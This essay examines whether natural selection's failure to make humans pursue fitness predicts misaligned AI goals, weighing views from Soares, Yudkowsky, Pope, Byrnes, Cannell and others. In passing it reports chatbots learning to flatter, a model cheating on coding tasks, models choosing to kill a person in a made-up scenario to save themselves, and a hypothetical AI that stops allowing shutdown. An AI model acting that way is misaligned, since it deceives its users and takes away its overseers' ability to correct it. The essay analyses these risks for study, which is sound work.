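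None of these reasons applies in the same way to training a language model. Pretraining computes a loss at every token, and the updates act on whatever concepts the network has formed so far. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes about twenty times as much storage as the human genome, and training sets every parameter directly. If evolution failed for reasons that training doesn't share, its failure is weak evidence that training will fail, and the argument from evolution is much weaker than when matching (a) is taken literally.

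That is a reason to discount one piece of evidence for pessimism, but it isn't evidence that training succeeds. Being able to change every weight doesn't help when two goals lead to the same behaviour in training, as in the maze with the red doors. Developers also share part of the genome's difficulty, because they can't yet reliably find "honesty" inside a network and attach a reward to it. Instead, they reward outputs that a judge approves of or that pass a test. These checks are crude detectors, and as with the chick, what the network learns depends on what happens to set them off.

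An animal whose genes set its adult synapses more or less one by one would be a closer biological parallel to AI training. *C. elegans* comes closest, but with only 302 neurons it has hardly any goals to compare with fitness.

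## Do humans show that selection fails to instil its own criterion?

The evolution argument rests on the premise that humans don't aim to spread their genes. The evidence for this ranges from condom use to national birth statistics, and some of it is much stronger than the rest. Critics also disagree about what natural selection's criterion is, and so about whether humans have departed from it.

### How people use their chances to reproduce

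Contraception is the usual example. Selection built a strong reward for sex, which used to lead to children, and a couple who use a condom get the reward without the child. Unlike a chick that mistakenly follows a red box, the couple know which act would give them descendants and choose a different one.

However, contraception can serve reproduction, since parents who space their births, or wait until they can afford a child, may raise more children to adulthood. Sperm donation is a better test because it offers men a chance to have far more descendants with little effort or expense. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a man who had fathered at least 550 children to stop donating. Dutch guidelines allow a donor up to 25, so even a man who kept to the rules could have about ten times as many children as a typical father, and other people would raise them. Yet very few men try to donate. The opportunity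 depends on this, since clinics would soon run out of women who needed a donor if most men tried. Women who turn down egg donation are weaker evidence, because it takes weeks of hormone injections and a minor operation.

The taste for sweet food is not a clear example of a desire that works against fitness. People buy diet drinks because they are sweet but provide almost no energy, so they evidently want sweetness for itself. But someone with plenty to eat may be healthier without the sugar, so the drink needn't reduce anyone's fitness. Eating too much chocolate is a better candidate, although the diseases it contributes to mostly kill people after they have had their children.

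Birth rates show the effect of such choices on whole populations. Global fertility has more than halved since the 1960s, according to Our World in Data. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts it at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, the level at which the United Nations considers a population constant without migration. Nearly a fifth, including China, Italy, South Korea and Spain, are below 1.4.

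The world as a whole may now be below replacement too. In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick circulated a paper that adjusts the UN's estimate for recent birth registrations. As Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports, they put fertility in 2026 at no more than 2.19, whereas the UN projects 2.23. They put the replacement level at about 2.20, higher than the usual 2.1, because more children die young in poor countries. They admit that the gap between fertility and replacement is within measurement error. The UN's central projection has fertility falling below replacement in about two decades, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

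Parents who have few children may not be giving up fitness, since two well-educated children might leave more grandchildren than five poor ones. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this in 2012 with records of about 14,000 people born in the Swedish city of Uppsala between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants. Children and grandchildren from small families did better at school and earned more. But in that population, parents with small families still had fewer descendants, because later generations didn't make up the difference.

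### How a proxy separates from its goal

Other animals also try to mate in ways that cannot produce offspring, even without contraceptives. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male beetles of the species *Julodimorpha bakewelli* trying to mate with beer bottles by a road in Western Australia. The males fly in search of females on the ground, which are large, brown and shiny, with small dents in their wing cases. The bottles were also large, brown and shiny, and had a band of small bumps near the base. Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles in the open, and within half an hour two of them had attracted males. In all, six males mounted the bottles and stayed until someone pulled them off. Ants were biting the genitals of one male at a bottle, and a dead male covered in ants lay a few centimetres away. A wine bottle of a different shade of brown attracted no males.

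John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, call this kind of separation proxy failure and try to explain it in general terms. Their main example is a rat hunt in Hanoi in 1902. The French colonial government feared plague and paid for dead rats, then for rat tails at one cent each. Thousands of tails came in, but people also reported live rats without tails, and some residents started breeding rats for the bounty. When the government ended the scheme, the breeders released their rats, leaving the city with more rats than before.

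In their terms, a *regulator* (the government) has a *goal* (fewer rats) and gives feedback to *agents* (the residents) by a *proxy* (tails). None of these has to be conscious. Proxy failure becomes likely under two conditions:

1. The feedback has consequences for the agents, so that whatever produces more of the proxy becomes more common.
2. Some ways of producing the proxy do nothing for the goal. Killing a rat in the sewers produces a tail and removes a rat, but breeding one in a cage only produces a tail.

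The bounty was meant to encourage the first way of getting tails, but it also paid for the second, which is often cheaper. John and colleagues think a regulator can rarely avoid the problem by dropping proxies, because it can reward only what it can observe, can't foresee every future situation, and has to rank its options on a single scale.

In people, sweetness is a proxy for nourishment, and a diet drink provides the sweetness without the nourishment. John and colleagues explain drug addiction in the same way. The brain uses dopamine activity as one of its proxies for value and strengthens the patterns of activity that lead to it. A drug raises dopamine activity directly, so the brain strengthens the patterns that lead to the drug, at the expense of those that lead to food and company.

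Humans put the bottles in the beetles' environment, whereas people invented chocolate, condoms and heroin themselves and kept making them because they were rewarding. John and colleagues argue more generally that any proxy reflects a limited set of past conditions, so even random change tends to separate it from the goal, but that searching for more of the proxy leads towards the very conditions in which the two separate. A cleverer animal is better at that search, which is probably the most worrying part of the human case for anyone who expects very capable AI.

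But pressure towards failure doesn't guarantee it. Failure is usually partial, and John and colleagues expect less of it where further selection acts on the regulator. Reward circuits do face such selection. The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, mentions a gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some populations. Such corrections take generations, though, and people can invent new drugs much faster. John and colleagues also say that nobody has rigorously tested their idea that more complex systems are more prone to proxy failure.

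Ainslie's commentary helps separate contraception from addiction. He proposes saying that a reward has hijacked someone only if the resulting preference is temporary, as when someone drinks and regrets it in the morning. Most couples who use contraception don't regret it, and Ainslie remarks that birth control can raise people's welfare while lowering their number of offspring. So contraception is a proxy failure if the goal is fitness but not if the goal is wellbeing, and these couples aren't failing by their own standards because they have goals other than fitness.

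### Is fitness the target or only the measure?

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI safety, objects that the target of natural selection is whatever trait it is favouring, not fitness. On his view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours that trait.

He imagines breeding moths for light wings. One gene has a light version and a dark version. Of 100 moths, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three-quarters of the second and half of the third. If every breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, these are the results:

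| Version | Copies before | Copies after | Fitness | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 120 | 5,400 | 45 | 60% | 67.5% |
| Dark | 80 | 2,600 | 32.5 | 40% | 32.5% |

This breeder selected for light wings, so it would be odd to say she selected for fitness. If she had preferred dark wings, the dark version would have had the higher fitness. Fitness is calculated the same way when there is no breeder and birds eat the dark moths.

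In nature, the favoured trait can also reverse. Light moths did well in England until factories blackened the trees, then dark ones did well, then light ones again when the air got cleaner. Some bacteria make a poison together with its antidote. Once only immune bacteria remain, the poison is a waste of energy and selection removes it. The antidote is then a waste too, and once both have gone, making the poison is an advantage again. Sotala argues that in cases like these, no single thing stays under selection long enough to be *the* criterion.

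He therefore compares people with the traits that selection favoured in their ancestors, and finds a good match. People still look after their children, get jealous, tell stories and care what others think of them. The desire for sex was never enough to produce descendants, because a baby needs years of care. Parents without contraceptives have also limited their families by neglect or by killing newborns. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, tend to have smaller families than farmers, so a modern couple with one child may be weighing children against other things much as foragers did. Most people haven't lost the wish for children. Zachary Neal and Jennifer Watling Neal found in 2022 that about 22% of adults in Michigan neither had children nor wanted any.

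One reply is that killing a newborn is a poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has already gone through the burdens and dangers of pregnancy. This is one reason contraception changes family size so much where it becomes available. Another reply is that old desires can produce new actions. People have always feared disease, but nobody could have predicted a worldwide smallpox vaccination campaign from how their ancestors dealt with disease. Breathing hardly changes when the world changes, but curiosity or the fear of death leaves the choice of action to reasoning, which can arrive at something without precedent.

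Sotala answers that an ancient listener would still have understood why people wanted to get rid of smallpox, and would probably have cheered. That seems right, and it is some evidence that values can last through a huge increase in ability.

Sotala is right that "fitness" is a summary of many different pressures, but that doesn't mean people who care about the summary have nothing to worry about. Selection favoured male beetles that mounted large, shiny, brown, dimpled things, and the male on the bottle is still doing that. By Sotala's measure he is a complete success. This approach is excellent for prediction, since anyone who knew the beetle's cues could have foreseen the trouble with bottles. But someone who had bred the beetles to get more beetles would not be reassured to hear that they had kept the trait exactly.

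### Do human numbers show success?

Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, accepts that selection has a criterion and argues that humans have met it very well. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* he proposes counting copies of human genes, a measure on which humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical species of great ape. He doesn't think it matters that many individuals have no children or never think about their genes, because he considers the species the right unit to assess. Selection works by trying many imperfect individuals, so individual failures are part of how it succeeds.

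Cannell also argues that if selection had failed, and intelligence regularly led species to stop reproducing, there might be ruins of other civilisations that died out for this reason. He grants that humans could not be here to notice if their own line had died out this way, but other species might have left traces, and nobody has found any.

The most direct reply, in the discussion below his essay, is that natural selection favours gene variants that become more common relative to their rivals, not large numbers. Suppose that carriers of some gene always leave 10% more young than other members of the population, but that the gene harms everybody as it spreads, perhaps because carriers strip the food supply. When the gene is rare, an animal without it leaves 1.1 surviving young on average. By the time every animal has the gene, one without it would leave only 0.8, so a carrier leaves 0.88.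 The gene takes over completely because its carriers do better than their neighbours at every stage, but a population that used to grow by 10% a generation now shrinks by 12%. A gene that harmed its carriers and helped everyone else would disappear.

Cannell answers that selection also acts between groups, so a gene that ruins its population may vanish along with it. This does happen, but competition within a species is usually much stronger, as the mice with the t-haplotype illustrate. His critics also object that he picked an extreme result, the very large number of humans, and then declared it the criterion all along. *Are humans misaligned with evolution*, a follow-up discussion, offers the defence that there is one "most correct mathematical measure" of success, the fitness of the species' whole set of genes. Calling it the correct measure doesn't settle the matter, since biologists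 ordinarily apply fitness to variants that compete within a species.

The population numbers are weaker evidence than they look. World population grew from about one billion in 1800 to more than eight billion mainly because fewer children died, and over the same period parents in one country after another began having fewer children. The missing ruins would be stronger evidence if many species had built civilisations, but as far as anyone knows only one has. Cannell does establish that the human case isn't an example of total failure. Humans far outnumber every other great ape, so they can't show that a mismatch between selection and goals leads straight to disaster by selection's standard.

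His measure also doesn't predict future population. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* reports that the UN expects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect one of about nine billion around 2056. Neither peak implies extinction. Groups with high birth rates may come to make up more of the population, and if the wish for children is partly inherited, selection will favour it, though this correction would be slow compared with cultural and technological change.

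### People who still want what serves reproduction

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argues that selection favours anything that comes into existence, lasts and gets copied, including ideas and tools as well as genes. Measured by lasting existence, she argues, humans are doing surprisingly well and might even spread to other stars. Others have made a similar case from everyday motives. People work hard to eat, stay alive, find partners and keep their children safe, even in cities very unlike the places where those desires evolved.

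Broadening the criterion makes it too easy to meet. If natural selection favours whatever exists, then a mountain counts as a success. Grace's point might support the prediction that AI systems will be good at lasting, but that isn't what worries people. Survival is also useful for almost any goal. Someone who cares only about painting has to stay alive to paint, so trying hard to survive is weak evidence that people value what selection favoured.

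The case from everyday motives is stronger but uneven. Leaving descendants requires surviving to adulthood and then having children. People in rich countries have become very good at surviving but are having fewer and fewer children. We would expect this from creatures for whom reproduction is one goal among many, since staying alive helps with nearly everything else they want, while raising children competes with those other goals.

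### Traits or molecules?

In some versions of the argument, people fail by selection's standard because they don't care about their DNA. In *A lot of people want kids*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a technology that replaces people's genomes with something else in exchange for longer, healthier lives. They expect nearly everyone to accept it eventually. They conclude that people like having children and families but don't care about propagating their DNA.

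A critique from 2026 answers that this confuses two meanings of "gene". One is a stretch of the DNA molecule, and the other is the unit of inheritance that Gregor Mendel inferred from his peas, long before anyone knew what it was made of. Selection works on the second kind. If it favoured copies of the molecule, animals could do well by packing each cell with spare copies of their genome, which would take few resources. But they don't, and human red blood cells even discard the nucleus that holds their DNA. Selection favours variants that help to produce new individuals who inherit them, whatever substance carries the inheritance. So parents who want children like themselves want something very close to what selection favoured, and Yudkowsky and Soares can't treat parents' lack of interest in molecules as evidence that selection failed to instil its criterion.

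This corrects a mistake and considerably weakens the genome-swapping example. In the past, DNA and inherited traits were always passed on together, so the history of selection fits either description, just as the training maze was compatible with seeking doors or seeking red things. We can't use that history to determine whether a person with an artificial genome and artificial descendants would count as a success.

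But the other examples don't rely on molecules. A man who never considers donating sperm gives up children who would have inherited his traits, whatever carries them. Parents who adopt love children who inherited nothing from them. The critique also suggests that people with a stronger urge to reproduce might have been worse at building the civilisation that allowed the population to explode. That is possible, but it is speculation about the species, and it doesn't explain why a particular man today passes up the chance to have so many children.

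### Caring about fitness somewhat

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, has a test for whether people *maximise* fitness, which is a separate question from whether they care about it at all. Suppose someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that will spread your genes as effectively as those atoms can. A creature that cared only about inclusive fitness would gladly accept. Or suppose someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful views with a calculation that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food. Most people would refuse both offers, for reasons that have nothing to do with the number of their descendants.

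Soares grants that people love and want children, but denies that this is reassuring. He argues that this love is already separate from genes, since parents wouldn't stop loving a child who somehow gave up having a genome. The two went together in the past because of how the world was, and the more power people get to rearrange the world, the more they can diverge. He expects the same of an AI that cares about human values "somewhat", alongside other things.

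The first half of this is hard to dispute, but the second is a prediction that the human record so far only partly supports. Fertility fell as people became richer and better able to plan. Care for existing children has survived the same changes, and in many countries parents now devote more time and money to each child than their grandparents could. Both motives served reproduction, but the desire to have children gives way to competing wishes while care for existing children has held up well, so it matters which of them an AI's concern for people would resemble.

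### What the answer depends on

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing people with different standards:

| Standard | How humans do |
|---|---|
| One person today, against the most descendants that person could have | Very badly, as sperm donation shows |
| One person in ancestral conditions, against what a forager could manage | Probably fairly well, though nobody can measure it directly |
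| Traits that selection favoured in the past | Well: most of the old desires are still there |
| Size of the species so far | Extremely well for a great ape |
| Size of the species in future | Unknown, with births at or near replacement and falling |

The first row is the most relevant to the argument as Hubinger and colleagues state it, because it concerns the goal that a single trained system pursues. Cannell's row would be more relevant if the worry were whether a whole industry of AI systems leaves humanity better or worse off. The table offers little support for the strong claim that a mismatch is catastrophic by default, because it describes only one species and one process of selection, and that species has so far flourished, measured by population.

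The weak claim is that a process which selects by one criterion can produce a mind whose main goals are something else, even when that mind fully understands the criterion. Sotala accepts a version of this, and the 2026 critique does not object to it. Cannell resists slightly, pointing out that people in ancient Sumer who lived for the success of their children and kin were pursuing reproduction about as explicitly as anyone could before biologists had the concept of inclusive fitness. He is probably right about them, but the claim is only about what can happen, so one biologist who understands inclusive fitness and happily stays childless is enough to establish it.

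## Which part of AI training corresponds to evolution?

The human case shows that selection by one criterion can produce a mind with other goals. How far this applies to AI depends on step 4 of the evolution argument, which requires AI training to be a process of the relevant kind. Evolution might correspond to the training run, to the whole research field, or to nothing, if engineers take its place by writing the code. Each answer is partly right about how developers build language models, and each leads to different expectations about what goals the models will learn.

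### Evolution as the training run

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the most direct comparison, in which gradient descent corresponds to natural selection. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they give the example of a squirrel that hoards nuts. As with the human taste for sugar, natural selection produced a useful instinct long before any squirrel could have planned for the winter.

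Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from gradient descent, because it strengthens whatever most easily improves a model's behaviour right away. If people rate flattery highly, training can produce a simple urge to flatter, and they think chatbots have acquired one. They also say that the training data fit two different aims equally well: helping people and getting people to say they were helped. In their account, developers play the role of natural selection rather than of engineers, because they reinforce the outputs they like without knowing what produces them.

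The squirrel's instinct came first because understanding came late or never. A language model, by contrast, usually gets its first reward after pretraining, when it already has detailed concepts of honesty and human welfare. Training could in principle make the model aim at these directly, though it may still instill the easier aim instead. We can't infer from the squirrel's history which aim a model will learn when both are available from the start. The flattery example also fits the other matchings. Raters rewarded flattery and the models learned to flatter, much as a child whose parents laugh at rude jokes learns to tell more of them.

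Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent and natural selection are very different. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* lists the training data, the genome's limited capacity, and gradient descent's direct adjustment of every parameter. They think these differences make AIs less likely to come to care about people. Looking like a good friend helped our ancestors survive, but a genome is too small to hold a complete guide to when lying is safe. Genes that made people really care about their friends were a compact way to make them look like good friends. Gradient descent has less need of this shortcut because it has room for an enormous number of separate conversational patterns. A model can also learn to predict kind remarks without becoming kind, just as it can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

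This is a plausible guess about how people came to be honest. But it weakens the original analogy, because the narrow genome is also one of the main reasons selection couldn't make animals want fitness itself. A training method without that limit might miss evolution's lucky accident but also avoid its failure. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they expect trouble from any method that grows a mind instead of designing it, with or without a parallel in biology. But then their case rests on the point about doors and red things, that many aims lead to the same behaviour in training, and the squirrel is only an illustration of it.

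Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that the theory makes no falsifiable predictions about current AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares do list behaviour they regard as evidence of alien drives, such as a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks and several that chose to kill a person in a made-up scenario to save themselves. Barnett and colleagues answer that cheating and self-preservation are thoroughly human. Both sides came up with their explanations after seeing the behaviour, so these cases don't help much in choosing between them.

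A mismatch also needn't be fatal. Joe Carlsmith criticises one of the book's central arguments in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, part of his series on building powerful AI safely. He aims for enough control over AI systems' motivations and options that people can use the systems' labour. A system might meet that standard with motives quite unlike a person's and unlike what its developers intended.

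### Byrnes's three conditions, applied to language models

Byrnes's objection to this matching was that it needs three things at once, and that developers probably wouldn't build human-level AI in a way that had all three. When he wrote *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* in 2021, the main language model he could discuss was GPT-3. Current models fit his conditions better than he expected, though not perfectly:

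| Condition | Evolution of the human brain | Learning in one lifetime | A current language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic search finds the inner system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The search does most of the design | Yes | Partly: genes supply the wiring plan and learning rules | Partly: people supply the architecture and training code |
| The inner system works without the search | Yes | No: the brain keeps learning as it works | Mostly: the parameters usually stay fixed in use |

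The answer in the second row depends on what counts as the design. People lay out the network and write the training code. Gradient descent then sets every parameter, including those that make up the model's procedures for adding numbers or planning a reply, and researchers have to reverse-engineer the network to find these procedures. But Byrnes cares most about who designs the *learning algorithm*. He argues that automatic search is best for things that are very complicated and quick to run, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, follow a few simple principles and can take weeks to run, so a search that had to test thousands of them would be extremely slow. People have designed most of the methods that train language models, which supports his argument.

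On the third condition, Byrnes thinks that a person whose brain stopped learning would be like someone with amnesia, unable even to follow a conversation. A language model can follow a conversation while its parameters stay fixed. It can also answer questions about an unfamiliar textbook if someone includes the book in its context, the text it receives as input.

Byrnes doubted that training would produce much of this ability to learn. One of his reasons was that training improves learning less when a model already has the knowledge it needs. A model that already knows biology, for example, can pass a biology quiz without learning from the textbook. This turned out to be a smaller obstacle than it looked, probably because a text predictor always encounters new material. The name of a character in chapter one helps it predict chapter two, however many novels it has already read. His other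 reason was that developers would have to solve learning twice, once in the training code and again inside the network. That difficulty remains, because what a model works out in one conversation is lost unless it is saved.

So a language model is like a brain in the second row and more like an evolved animal in the third. Byrnes allowed for this combination and thought it gave the evolution analogy its best chance of being sound. He also said it has no precedent in nature, since animals start life with instincts but without a web of knowledge about the world. If he's right, neither comparison is close enough to support many conclusions about language models without evidence from the models themselves.

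### A lifetime as the training run

Quintin Pope is the best-known advocate of the lifetime comparison apart from Byrnes. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduced him as a leading researcher in shard theory, an approach to alignment that focuses on similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) describes evolution as a two-level process in which selection shapes the reward circuits and learning rules, and each brain then learns from them over a lifetime.

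Selection can't change a person's rewards during that lifetime. If a young man gives up dating to play chess, his genes can't start rewarding him for something else. They can only become rarer in the next generation. Since the signals that trained his brain didn't measure his fitness, Pope thinks it was predictable that his goals would differ from it, and that this is no evidence about what happens when developers apply a training signal directly to the network whose behaviour they care about.

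Pope also objects to describing the ancestral world as training and the modern world as deployment. A girl who loves chocolate learned her tastes in the modern world, with chocolate already around. Ancient and modern people are more like two training runs that start from the same code and use different data, so a difference between them isn't evidence that a trained system will behave oddly when it gets new inputs.

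That seems right, and it makes the usual examples much weaker, though still useful. The two runs share a reward function that evolved in one environment and now trains learners in another. Developers do something similar when they fit a reward model to judgements of an older system's answers, then use it to train a newer system whose answers no judge has seen. The chocolate example is a fair warning about reusing a reward model in this way, even if it provides little evidence about a finished model with fixed parameters.

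Barnett and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the lifetime comparison. They expect a close connection between experience and values, because gradient descent and human learning both change the network that produces behaviour. For example, a child who grows up where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably think so too.

The example is less reassuring than it sounds, because the culture relies on the child's reward circuits, which make other people's approval pleasant and their anger painful, to teach its rule. Without them, the same upbringing might produce someone who knows the rule but doesn't care about it. The prediction is also easy because everyone in the culture agrees on the rule. Parents have much less success passing on values that their neighbours don't share.

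Language models and children also learn from different things. A child gets food, pain and comfort from the first day, along with fairly few words, whereas a model reads far more text than any person could before it gets its first reward. The lifetime comparison is the best of the three for understanding how training changes a network, but it is a poor guide to what the network learns from. Pope makes only the modest claim that it is more informative than evolution, which he calls "a stupidly low bar".

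If the comparison holds, developers should be able to change a model's goals in fairly predictable ways by changing its data and rewards. They should also expect rewards to produce goals that nobody planned, since people with nearly the same innate rewards become monks, gamblers and accountants.

### The research field, and the comparison with breeding

AI developers can look at the results and change the reward function between training runs or even during one. No one can do this for the squirrel or the child. Of the three matchings, only (c), which puts the research field in evolution's place, has a separate row for such changes.

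It also separates two gaps that people often run together. The first is between the reward and what the learner comes to value, as when someone loves a friend and not the pleasant feeling that the friendship gives. The second is between what the learner values and what the designers wanted. In people, the first gap is between their values and their brains' rewards, and the second is between their values and fitness. A developer might close the second gap without closing the first. For example, a reward for honest answers might produce a model that cares about honesty, as the developer wanted, and not about reward.

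A 2026 essay suggests a fourth comparison, selective breeding. Breeders choose both the selection criterion and the animals' surroundings, as developers choose the training text, the tasks and the rewards. People turned wolves into dogs by keeping the animals that behaved well around people, not by selecting for general fitness, and modern dogs meet that criterion fairly well. According to the essay, they have smaller adrenal glands than wolves, lower stress hormone levels, and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Dogs that attack people without provocation mostly come from breeds selected for aggression.

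An experiment on foxes supports the idea that selecting for behaviour can change motives. In 1959 Dmitri Belyaev and Lyudmila Trut began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, choosing the parents by how they reacted to a person. They did not train the foxes. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were eager for human contact, whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters as dogs do. Belyaev and Trut selected only on what the foxes did, but evidently produced animals that wanted human company.

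No breeder has ever had an animal cleverer than they were, so dogs don't show that the method is safe with a learner like that. In the essay's example, a superintelligent dog could replace humanity with better owners, who would love it more and throw the ball for longer. A trait that suits us in a weak animal might not suit us in a powerful one. Breeding also has side effects, as with the deer that gained weight. People who bred dogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe.

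The essay combines the two better comparisons, learning in a brain and breeding. Gradient descent makes small, targeted changes to the network itself, as learning does in a brain, but developers choose what to reward, as breeders do. Genes fix a human brain's rewards, and some of those rewards are bad from everyone else's point of view. It can feel good to bully someone or to get away with a lie, but developers can leave such rewards out of AI training.

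But the essay goes too far when it says that developers have complete control over the reward function and can select whatever behaviour they please. They can write any function they like, but it can respond only to what a judge notices or a test checks. A breeder has the same problem with a dog that steals food only when nobody is looking. Developers also can't read all the text that goes into pretraining. They still have far more control than evolution had, because they can filter data, correct a bad reward, or go back to an earlier copy of the network and try again, though each of these remedies requires someone to notice that something is wrong.

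So the comparisons with breeding and with the research field both predict that developers will fix the faults they can see, and that most of the remaining faults will be ones their tests missed. How serious those are depends on how much the finished system's circumstances can differ from the test conditions.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that some AI system would start to generalise well beyond its training, perhaps very suddenly, and master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would not need specific training for its greatest feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He expected that its good behaviour would prove shallow and break down at the same time. He called this the "sharp left turn" and based the prediction largely on human history, in which people came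 to understand inclusive fitness without adopting it as their goal.

His explanation for the difference is that skills converge because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done, and mistakes about these lead to failure. Nothing similar makes goals converge, so a system that falls into this "attractor well" could be optimising for almost anything. Some safety training may also conflict with these skills. Suppose a company trains an AI to let certain characters switch it off in video games. If the AI later becomes able to plan well in any setting, it may work out that it can't achieve its other aims once it is off, and may then stop letting itself be switched off.

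This prediction has two parts, a rapid jump in ability and a failure of alignment to keep up, and Pope's main criticism is aimed at the first. He thinks he knows why human abilities jumped. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only changes in the genome carry over. Once people could pass on knowledge through culture, a vast amount of learning that had been going to waste began to accumulate. Assume that a brain makes two small changes per second, that a generation lasts 20 years, and that only one ten-thousandth of what a person learns survives in the culture:

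$$\frac{2\text{ per second}\times 20\text{ years}}{10{,}000}\approx\frac{1.26\times10^{9}}{10^{4}}\approx 10^{5}$$

If each change in a brain counts for at least as much as one generation of selection, culture moves about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. This estimate is very rough, because nobody knows how to compare the two kinds of change, but culture would be faster even if the estimate were much too high. In MacKay's example with 10,000 genes, a sexual population gains about 40 good genes per generation. If that counts as 40 bits, and a change in a brain as one bit, culture is still about 3,000 times as fast.

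AI developers have no such store of wasted learning, according to Pope. They spend most of their computing power on training one large network and fairly little on searching for better ways to train it. They do start each new model from scratch, but each uses much more computation than the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would add up to only about 11% of the newest one. To repeat what happened to humans, he writes, a developer would have to do three things:

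1. Build an inner learner whose own training signal makes no reference to human values.
2. Give it about a billion times as much optimising power as the outer process.
3. Let it run without supervision.

Pope considers this an absurd way to build AI, even for someone who cares only about performance. He cites a method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer one. Later researchers got about the same results with almost no inner loop.

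Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training but rejects Pope's conclusion. Byrnes argues that to make progress, people must select good ideas and keep building on them, as well as pass them on. If you lock some mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, they come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new data. They can tell which ideas make sense, and this judgement improves with practice. People went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with roughly the brains they had 100,000 years ago, and progress is still speeding up, so culture didn't give humanity a single jump that then ended.

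In January 2025 Byrnes thought publicly available AI models didn't have this combination to any significant degree. They could judge ideas, but they didn't accumulate what they learned from doing so. He expected some future method to supply what was missing, probably over a longer period than a single training run. So he and Pope disagree less about human history than about what AI developers have already achieved. Pope thinks training on human culture gives AI the benefit of the human jump from the start, while Byrnes thinks the important change comes when AI systems can extend that culture without help.

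Byrnes replaces the evolution analogy with a story about a minor goddess, Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to have high inclusive fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and sensible rewards for things like sugar and avoiding injury, then tests the design in Africa, where it works well. When she returns today, people are taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and exploring imaginary landscapes on screens indoors. Although she designed every reward herself, she didn't foresee this, because humans had changed their surroundings so much.

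Since Ev is a designer, the story avoids Pope's objection that evolution couldn't plan. It fits matching (c) and supports a fairly modest prediction, that developers will be surprised by what their systems do with options the developers never considered. But Ev stayed away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch their systems and correct them, as long as people can follow what the systems are doing and still have the power to intervene.

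The second part of Soares's prediction, about alignment, needs separate evidence. Some researchers, including Beren Millidge, argue that alignment should generalise further than ability. As Byrnes puts their case, it is usually easier to know what you want than how to get it. For example, he does not know how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. An AI that learned human preferences could apply them to technologies no one has invented yet.

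Byrnes fairly replies that the AI also has to be motivated by those preferences, and to stay motivated as it discovers new options. But human history doesn't show motives collapsing when abilities grow. As Sotala pointed out, most of the old desires lasted. They stopped matching fitness, which no one had wanted in the first place. On this evidence, a developer should worry less that a system will lose a good motive during a jump in ability than that it never had the motive and its earlier circumstances hid this.

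Soares said he might change his mind if AI systems passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. He didn't specify the levels and admitted he only hoped to recognise them when he saw them, so the progress since 2022 doesn't clearly count for or against his view. He said in advance that models that answer moral questions well wouldn't reassure him, because knowing the right answer is part of ability.

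### Learning inside the trained system

Pope's reassurance holds only if developers don't build one powerful learner inside another and leave it alone. Some features of current systems are a step toward that arrangement.

When a model learns from the text in its context, gradient descent is the outer process and this in-context learning is the inner one. What the model learns this way is normally lost when the conversation ends, just as what an animal without culture learns is lost when it dies. But the model starts the next conversation with everything it got from training, whereas a newborn animal starts with only what its genes provide.

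Long chains of reasoning are a closer parallel. The model may spend many thousands of tokens trying ideas and dropping the bad ones before it gets a single mark for its final answer. One reader of Pope's essay suggested that this nearly meets his three conditions. It does have something in common with a life that selection judges only by the number of offspring. Three differences remain, though:

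- Gradient descent adjusts the parameters using every token in the chain, but selection can't copy what an animal learned into its descendants' genes.
- The reasoning starts from a network that already contains a great deal about human values.
- The two levels use similar amounts of computing power. Generating a token takes roughly a third as much arithmetic as training on it, so the inner process has nothing like a billionfold advantage.

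Developers are responsible for supervising the model. They can read its reasoning as long as it stays in ordinary language, but rewarding only the final answer does nothing to keep it readable.

The parallel with culture gets stronger if AI systems pass on what they learn. An agent can save notes for later agents to read, and developers can train the next model on text that the last one wrote. Pope accepts that AI systems that gather and refine their own training data could improve quickly. He considers this riskier than AI systems researching better training methods, because a feedback loop might gradually shift their values away from ours. He still expects a smaller jump than culture gave humans, because AI development wastes far less learning than humans did before culture.

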